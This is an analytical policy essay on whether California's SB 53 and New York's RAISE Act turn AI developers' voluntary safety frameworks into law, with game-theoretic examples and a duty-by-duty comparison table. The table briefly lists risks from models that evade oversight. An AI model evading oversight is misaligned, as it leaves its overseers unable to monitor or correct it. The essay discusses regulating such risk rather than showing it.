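# SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that make AI developers' voluntary safety commitments binding

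## The voluntary commitments, the vetoed 2024 bill and the two state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are the first two US state laws on the catastrophic risks of the most capable AI models. Both became law in 2025. They require the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce the risk that their models contribute to mass death or enormous damage. Most of the leading American developers already published such a document. Some had started voluntarily in 2023, and in 2024 a larger group promised two governments that they would do the same. The sponsors of both bills cited this history when they argued for the new requirements.

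### The White House and Seoul commitments

A voluntary commitment here means a public promise by an AI developer that no law required at the time. A government first collected a set of these on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limits. The remaining promises concerned labels for AI-generated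 content, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed up that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The full wording, which appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), is narrower than the fact sheet suggests. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also wrote that they intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so two years before SB 53 they already expected the law to replace them eventually.

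Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, pointed out at the time that the promises were non-binding and that no mechanism existed to enforce them. He added, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, that the companies surely already tested their products before release, and that only the use of outside testers was new. If a promise merely describes what a company already does, a law that copies it may be easy to accept but may also change very little.

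The second set was more demanding. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven of the original White House signatories, along with Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

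Each company promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which the UK government (2024) said would take place in France in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies would set thresholds at which a model's risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they would keep risk below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They would also tell the public how they were doing this, except for sensitive information, and explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking it.

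From the start, the same text has allowed the companies to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

Several people who welcomed the Seoul text treated it as a step towards legislation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UK government that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, speaking as safety adviser to xAI, said it "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

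### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

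In most of these documents, the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests its models for it at stated times. If a model gets close to having that capability, the company tightens security around the weights and adds protections against misuse. If those protections are not ready, it holds the model back. METR found measures to limit misuse after release in all twelve documents, but it found capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in nine each, and conditions for halting development in only eight.

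The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a typical threshold. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. At that level, OpenAI requires tighter security controls, as well as strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. The next level, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. If a model reaches it, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

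OpenAI says its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Under the OpenAI framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends whether to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company also writes the thresholds and can revise them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. Some revision is to be expected in such a fast-moving field, and the Seoul text allowed for it, but it means a company can change its commitments while keeping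 the framework's title. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that even the fuller frameworks of that year had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

Before it turned to codifying voluntary commitments, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its author was Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. According to legislative staff's later summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations, and more than $100 million, to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build in a way to shut the whole system down, and take reasonable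 measures against critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm.

SB 1047 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. That went well beyond the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the developer's own thresholds, because the bill would have set a legal test. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the bill's coverage. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

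Much of Silicon Valley fought the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, rather than to audits or shutdown switches. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions of a large system. He argued that any such law had to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was going.

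Newsom agreed with Wiener that regulation was needed. He wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. He did not seem to reject binding safety duties in principle, which left an opening for a second bill.

### "Trust but verify"

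On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three outside experts would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group circulated a draft report in March 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) released the final version on 17 June.

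*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Because developers know most about their own models, the report asked them to disclose what they know. To verify these disclosures, it recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. It cited tobacco and energy companies, whose internal knowledge of harms had reached the public late, but said it did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. It also advised lawmakers to make any legal threshold adjustable as the technology changed.

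Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in the report that many companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger action, but wrote that only time would show whether real accountability followed. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, they also observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to others, and perhaps break no existing law. An employee who reported the breach might then fall outside whistleblower protections, many of which cover only violations of the law.

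### The two laws

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener was again the author, and the bill's sponsors, which in California are the groups that promote a bill, were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at roughly five to eight. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Wiener kept the kind of size test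 that Newsom had criticised, but he gave up most of what the vetoed bill would have imposed on companies above the threshold: the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the penalties tied to computing costs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a response to the working group's recommendations.

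New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the California report came out. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required a written safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours, and it prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages give for a $100 million training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it through a follow-up act, known as a chapter amendment. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

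### The codification argument

The sponsors of both bills argued in 2025 that the bills only made existing promises by leading developers legally binding. If so, a company that was keeping its promises would have little to change and little reason to object.

Much of that can be checked. One question is whether the statutes require what the companies promised at the White House and in Seoul, or more, or less. Another is whether the companies were keeping those promises before the law required it. If they were not, a duty that looks like a formality on paper would be a new burden in practice. It also matters whether the argument persuaded any company or trade association that would otherwise have fought the bills, or whether the opponents had other concerns. The hardest question is whether developers will promise less, since they still write their own frameworks, can now be penalized for breaking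 them, and may find smaller promises safer.

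## What the sponsors argued, and whether the reasoning holds

The codification argument is older than SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Wiener used it in August 2024 to defend SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed a month later. After OpenAI sent a letter opposing SB 1047, Wiener replied that the bill would have large labs do "what they've already committed to doing", meaning test for catastrophic risk, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. KQED quoted him making the same point after Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress opposed the bill. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, released when the bill cleared the legislature, he called it "light touch" and said it codified commitments the largest AI companies had already made.

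It was odd to describe SB 1047 as making voluntary commitments binding, since its audits, shutdown requirement and release ban went well past the White House and Seoul promises. A year later Wiener said almost the same thing about SB 53, which contained none of those measures, so the description can't be very exact for either bill.

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener credited the labs with "admirable commitments" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, but complained that nobody could enforce them and that such commitments rarely work out well for the public. So by September 2024 he had already argued both that a law would be easy to live with because the promises existed, and that it was necessary because they bound no one.

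### The argument in 2025

Bores gave the fullest version of the argument in the spring of 2025, before the RAISE Act came to a vote, in an interview for *The RAISE Act*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The bill then required developers to have a safety plan, have a third party look at it, disclose serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Bores said these requirements were largely in line with what the companies had promised during the Biden administration. As evidence that the bill was not too onerous, he said the companies had mostly committed to it already and in many cases were following its spirit even where they fell short of its precise terms.

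Co-sponsor Gounardes (2025) wrote in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* on 12 June that many major companies had voluntarily committed to create safety plans, but that no law required them to. He said that writing the protections into law would ensure that no company had an incentive to cut corners.

The best-known statement came on 9 July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 to cover safety frameworks. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations* names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments, links to the Seoul text, and continues, "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsoring groups, published nearly the same sentence about the same four companies that day, so the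 two had probably agreed on the wording.

A week later, Wiener led with a different argument when he presented the bill to the Assembly's privacy committee. His opening speech, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), relied on the recommendations of Newsom's working group. That was sensible, since he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt. He returned to the companies' promises on 11 September, when the committee heard the amended bill and its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether nefarious actors would bother to obey it. Wiener replied that the large labs had all committed to take safety steps, and that the bill called for them to be transparent about it. At the same hearing, which CalMatters also transcribed, Adam Billen of Encode said SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to those promises.

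In New York, Bores kept using the argument while he waited for Hochul to decide. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) quotes him describing the bill as regulation so light that it amounts to "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it." A week later, TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025) quoted him saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". The word "all" was too strong, because the bill then still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

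The California legislature argued more carefully in finding (l), one of the findings at the start of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It acknowledged that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish voluntary frameworks. But it added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and that reporting therefore had to be mandatory, standardized and objective.

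Unlike Wiener's press release, finding (l) credits the developers with a practice without addressing whether they had promised it. It also treats that practice as inadequate, which commits the legislature to asking for more than some developers were doing. On this account, the law makes the better companies' practices a minimum for all of them.

The argument became less prominent in New York once the RAISE Act was signed. When Hochul signed it on 19 December, the sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), did not mention voluntary commitments. It emphasized what the act required beyond California's law, including a dedicated office and incident reports within 72 hours. Legislators tend to play down a bill's demands while seeking votes, and have reason to emphasize them after it passes. But The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex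 Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025), published that same month, quotes Bores saying that the act holds developers to commitments they had already made publicly.

### Promises and warnings

Another common argument for regulating AI relies on industry leaders' own warnings about the danger. If the people building a technology warn that it might help someone make a biological weapon, a legislature has reason to act. The documents show that the sponsors used both this argument and the one about promises throughout.

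Wiener's post-veto statement already combined the companies' warnings about AI with their voluntary commitments. His July 2025 release does the same in consecutive paragraphs, saying that the most advanced companies acknowledge growing risks of catastrophic damage, that they have made voluntary commitments to address those risks, and that SB 53 codifies the commitments. In June, Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. The New York sponsors' statement of 31 July, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), relies entirely on a warning and doesn't mention the commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the world was not taking the biological risk seriously, and the sponsors replied that he was right and was making their case for them. In September, Senator Scott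 Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* reprinted his July passage on the commitments next to a comment from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that leaders of major AI companies agree AI could cause catastrophes.

It made sense for the sponsors to keep both arguments, because they address different doubts. Hearing that OpenAI has promised to test for a danger will not persuade a legislator who thinks the danger is science fiction, but it might persuade one who takes the danger seriously and worries about driving companies out of the state.

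Bores liked to compare AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and denied it. The comparison is imperfect, because AI executives talk about the danger openly at conferences. But an AI company might still know from its own tests that a product is dangerous and sell it anyway, which is why Bores wanted the release ban.

### Feasibility and cost

The codification argument combines four claims: that companies can comply, that complying will cost them little extra, that their rivals will have to meet the same standard, and that companies will no longer be able to drop their promises quietly. These claims need different evidence, and some are in tension with each other.

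Feasibility is the easiest of the sponsors' claims to establish. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so writing one is possible. In August 2025, the New York sponsors also cited the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed it. The sponsors wrote in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) that opponents had called such safeguards bad for business, or impossible for the most advanced developers to follow, and that the signatures showed this "was always a lie".

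The signatures are decent evidence against the claim that such rules are impossible to follow, but weaker evidence against the claim that they are bad for business, because a European law already applied to the companies when they signed. A company may sign a code because that is the easiest way to obey a law it would rather not have. Wiener also noted in his September release that developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU act, whereas SB 53 makes them publish. Signing the European code is therefore little evidence on whether publication exposes trade secrets or helps attackers, which were among the concerns opponents raised in California.

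The European rules lend some support to the sponsors' claim about cost, because a company that has to write a safety plan for the EU can reuse much of it in California and New York.

The relevant cost is what a company spends under the law beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose that the tests described in a company's framework cost $10 million a year, and that the law adds $1 million for lawyers, reports and record-keeping. (These figures and those below are invented.) The law then adds $1 million to the spending of a company that already runs the tests, but $11 million to that of a company that promised the same tests and skipped them. The sponsors' reassurance is true only of the first company.

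Bores seems to have believed that some companies were keeping their safety commitments and others were not, or at least that a company could go from one to the other. In the spring he said that companies were in many cases already doing what the bill required. In the autumn he wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft "have failed to meet voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety". If the autumn statement is right, the law would burden these companies more than the spring statement implied.

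Opponents could also argue that a bill that cost companies little was unnecessary. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 53 unless amended, told the July hearing that many companies were already investing heavily in safety practices such as red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses). Supporters could take the same testimony as proof that the bill would be cheap to comply with.

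The sponsors' best answer is that the law works like insurance. It might place almost no burden on a well-behaved company in a calm year and constrain it only when it is under pressure. On the podcast, Bores described a company with a written safety plan that finds itself two months behind in the race to build human-level AI and decides to skip a test. This position is coherent, but it implies that the law will sometimes be a heavy burden, and that the burden will be greatest when the law is doing the most good.

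### A race between two companies

In his op-ed, Bores imagined Company A, which spends six months on safety testing, and Company B, which spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so next time it cuts its testing to three months, and both companies keep cutting.

For example, suppose companies A and B are competing for customers worth $200 million in profit over one generation of models. If they launch at the same time, they split the profit evenly. If one launches three months ahead, it earns $140 million and the other earns $60 million. Shorter testing also makes an accident more likely, and the added risk costs the company that cut its testing $20 million on average in lawsuits and lost business.

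| | B tests for six months | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for six months** | A $100m, B $100m | A $60m, B $120m |
| **A tests for three months** | A $120m, B $60m | A $80m, B $80m |

If B tests for six months, A makes $120 million by cutting its own testing to three months and $100 million by not cutting. If B tests for three months, A makes $80 million by cutting and $60 million by not cutting. So A makes $20 million more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and make $80 million each, when they would have made $100 million each if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforceable promise to test for six months doesn't help, since each company gains by breaking it. A law requiring both to test for six months would leave each $20 million richer, so a company could sincerely want a law against something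 it is doing.

Bores's story is more plausible for AI companies facing catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, than for those facing ordinary software bugs. Much depends on how much a company expects to lose through accidents, which the example puts at $20 million. Launching early is worth $40 million in the example, whether that means getting ahead of a rival or not falling behind one. A company that expected short testing to cost it more than $40 million would test for six months without being told to. That may be normal for ordinary defects, which annoy paying customers. It is less likely for the catastrophic risks that these laws cover, because most of the harm would fall on strangers and a company can't lose more than it owns.

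The companies also compete again with each new generation of models, which gives them some reason to keep testing properly. Suppose A tests for six months as long as B does, but switches permanently to three months if B ever cheats. If B cheats, it gains $20 million once and then loses $20 million in every later generation, when both companies make $80 million instead of $100 million. B will keep testing for six months if it values profits in each generation at least half as much as profits in the one before. This works only if A can see what B is doing and B cares about later generations. A company that believes the first to build transformative AI will win everything has little reason to care about them. Bores opened his op-ed by saying that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe the race in roughly those terms.

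The problem could be real, but SB 53 may not solve it, because it requires each large developer to follow its own framework rather than a common testing period. If A's framework promises six months of testing and B's promises three, the law holds each to its own promise, and A makes $60 million while B makes $120 million. A can avoid this by rewriting its framework to promise less testing. The developers would then compete by weakening their frameworks, with the same payoffs and the same bad result.

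SB 53 levels the field in two narrower ways. It stops a large developer from advertising six months of tests and secretly running three. It also requires large developers that had published no safety framework to write one and follow it. Companies below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, as Wiener told Dixon in September, so a small company could still gain an advantage over a large one by doing less on safety.

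The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it would have gone further. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk applied to both A and B, whatever they had written in their safety plans. Bores had a fair argument that even this resembled an existing promise, since companies had said in Seoul that they would hold back models whose risks they couldn't bring below their own thresholds. But courts, not the companies, would have interpreted "unreasonable". According to Newsio's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores* (2025), Bores said that opponents pushed back fiercely on this part of the bill. The sponsors faced an awkward trade-off, because holding every company to one standard means requiring some of them to do more than they promised.

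### How large a fine would have to be

The same example gives the size of the fine that would keep the companies honest. Assume that both have promised six months of tests and that the law penalises whichever breaks its promise. Cutting the tests to three months gains a company $20 million. Call that gain *G*, the fine *F*, and the chance that the company ends up paying it *p*. On average the company expects to lose *p* × *F*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* × *F* exceeds *G*, or in other words once

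*F* > *G* / *p*.

Suppose a company cares only about money and would gain $20 million from a breach. If the chance of a penalty is 25%, the fine has to exceed $80 million to deter it. At 50% the fine has to exceed $40 million, and at 10% it has to exceed $200 million. The chance may well be low, because somebody has to discover the breach, the attorney general has to bring a case, and a court has to agree.

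If a violation has a 25% chance of being penalized, SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation would deter only shortcuts worth less than $250,000. The RAISE Act's original maximums of $10 million and $30 million would deter shortcuts worth up to $2.5 million and $7.5 million. A case with many separate violations could cost a developer more, but for a single broken promise all of these figures are far below $80 million.

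A company that breaks a safety commitment risks more than a fine. If the breach becomes public, customers may leave, employees may quit, and legislators may pass a stricter law. Suppose these consequences would cost the company $79 million, and cheating would gain it $20 million. Under a voluntary commitment, if outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the breach, the company's expected loss is $7.9 million, so it cheats. Now suppose a law adds a $1 million fine and raises the chance of discovery to 25% by requiring public reports and protecting whistleblowers. The expected loss rises to $20 million, equal to the gain, and the fine accounts for only $250,000 of that loss.

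This suggests the reporting and whistleblower sections of SB 53 could matter far more than its penalties. It also means the law depends on a breach being embarrassing, and it may not be if the public loses interest or every company is committing the same breach.

### Can companies still drop their promises?

SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework whenever it likes, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The sponsors' December announcement describes a similar rule in New York. This disclosure was already in the Seoul text as a voluntary commitment, but under these rules failing to make it breaks the law.

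SB 53's wording appears to let a company weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version the next day, and wait up to 30 days to explain the change publicly. The transparency report that the company must publish with a new model would give some earlier warning, because it has to summarise the risk assessments and other steps taken under the framework.

SB 53 does more about promises that a company leaves in place but ignores. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying in July that developers would define their own safety protocols, make them public, "and then they will have to follow them". The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. It closes the whistleblower gap that Newsom's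 working group had noticed, because ignoring the framework now violates the act, and the act protects employees who report violations.

### Objections

A company might fairly object that it announced a plan in a fast-moving field on the understanding that it could change the plan, and never promised to be legally bound. This objection has force against a fixed rule such as the RAISE Act's original release ban. It has much less against SB 53, which leaves companies almost as free to change their plans, and the companies that signed the White House commitments had expected regulation to replace those commitments. The companies did not agree to a penalty, but legislatures don't need their consent to impose one, and the sponsors claimed only that the required conduct was familiar.

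The worry about vagueness is harder to answer. Suppose one company promises to have outside experts attack every new model for 500 hours before release, and another promises "appropriate external testing". If both stop after 100 hours, the attorney general has an easy case against the company that made the more useful promise, and hardly any case against the other. Company lawyers will see that vague wording lowers the chance of a penalty. Under the formula, if it cuts that chance from 25% to 5%, the fine needed to deter a $20 million shortcut rises from $80 million to $400 million.

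Supporters can reply that SB 53 lists ten subjects every framework has to address, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, so a company can't simply leave out the difficult ones. Publication also lets researchers and journalists compare companies' frameworks. Still, the act requires a developer only to describe how it approaches each subject, and a description can cover everything required and still be vague. Going by the sponsors' December account, New York's final version guards against this somewhat better, because it requires detailed descriptions and lets the new office issue rules. Neither law removes the temptation, and how much companies have given in to it has to be judged from the evidence since the laws passed.

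Others suspect the leading companies of wanting the law for their own advantage. When Wiener promised a level playing field, he was in effect offering the companies with the most thorough frameworks a way to impose similar costs on their competitors. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, is an obvious target. The table shows what such a company might gain. If A tests for six months and B for three, A makes $60 million and B makes $120 million. A law that forced both to test for six months would give each $100 million, so A would gain $40 million and B would lose $20 million. A would probably lobby for the law and B against it, both out of self-interest. Yet their combined profits would rise from $180 million to $200 million and the public would be safer, so A's motives are very weak evidence of whether the law is good.

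The suspicion would be more damaging if the laws kept new competitors out. But SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and Bores told the podcast that the RAISE Act would probably cover fewer than ten companies, so the rivals affected are other large companies.

The last objection concerns why companies make voluntary promises. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves to head off political action. It assumes that people bear a cost when they organise to demand a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and getting it passed would cost $30 million in time and effort. People will campaign for it, for a net benefit of $70 million. But if the firms voluntarily take measures worth $75 million, the strict law would add only $25 million. That is less than the campaign would cost,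 so nobody campaigns and the firms avoid the strict law.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, wrote that self-regulation could be a powerful way for an industry to forestall government rules, because it shows legislators that the industry can police itself.

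If AI companies made their promises for this reason, a law that copies the promises sets the standard at a level the companies chose because it was low enough to suit them. The effect on later promises may be worse. In the chemical study, firms restrained themselves because they feared something stricter. If a legislature commits to requiring only what companies have already promised, it removes that fear, and a company that wants an easy law next time has reason to promise less now. The reassurance that made SB 53 easier to accept could therefore weaken the promises that later laws would draw on. The sponsors don't address this in their statements.

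A stricter law may not have been politically feasible. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that voluntary agreements are sometimes weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a stronger one, such as an environmental tax. California's legislature passed a stricter AI bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, Wiener's realistic alternative to writing the companies' promises into law may have been to leave them voluntary for another year.

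## How closely the legal texts match the promises

Readers can check Wiener's claim that SB 53 codifies the companies' commitments by comparing the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces in full, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). For New York, the relevant text is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a chapter amendment that repealed the body of the act the legislature had passed in June 2025 and replaced it. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

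New York's legislature copied, almost word for word, California's list of ten items that a safety framework must cover, along with the finding that the major developers had already made voluntary frameworks an industry best practice. The main difference is that California's law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each item, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

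In the table below, "already promised" means the Seoul text contains the substance of the duty. "Promised by some" means the Seoul text covers the subject only in general terms, but some developers went further in their own frameworks. "New" means the Seoul text has no real counterpart. The numbers refer to the ten items in section 22757.12(a) of SB 53.

| Duty in the state laws | Closest promise in the Seoul text | Status |
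|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and adhere to the commitments | Already promised |
| 1. Standards and best practices | Take best practice and international standards into account | Already promised |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, with reasons and examples | Already promised, in a stronger form |
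| 3. Safeguards | Safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Already promised, in a stronger form |
| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Go ahead only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | Already promised for release; promised by some for internal use |
| 5. Use of outside assessors | External red teaming, and an explanation of any other outside role | Already promised |
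| 6. Updating the framework | Publish changes and the reasons for them | Already promised; the yearly review and 30-day deadline are new |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Robust security for unreleased weights | Already promised |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Only a process for models that cross a threshold | New |
| 9. Internal governance | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Already promised |
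| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | Assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" | Promised by some |
| Transparency report with each new model | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Already promised in part; risk summaries at each release are new |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Share sensitive details with governments "as appropriate" | New |
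| Reports of critical safety incidents to the state | "Work toward information sharing" | New |
| Whistleblower protection (California only) | None | New |
| Ban on materially false statements about risk | None | New |
| Disclosure statement and fees (New York only) | None | New |

The Seoul signatories had already promised seven of the ten items and most of another. Internal use is labeled "promised by some" because eight of the twelve frameworks METR compared had conditions for halting development, and so applied to models that the company had not released. Wiener's claim therefore holds up well for the contents of a framework.

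The resemblance is weaker than it looks in the table, though, because SB 53 requires only descriptions. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would have outsiders attack their models. Under item 5, a company could apparently write that it rarely or never uses outside assessors and still have described its approach.

The Seoul signatories were also supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". In SB 53, a threshold only helps the company identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the act doesn't require that anyone else be able to tell when a model has crossed it.

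Some Seoul promises have no counterpart in either law, including those to help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, encourage outsiders to find vulnerabilities, and research wider social risks. The sponsors deserve little blame for these omissions because they were writing bills about catastrophes.

### Where the laws ask for more

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York gives it 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The companies that made the White House commitments had promised to share information about risks with governments, but the commitments did not set a deadline or list which events to report.

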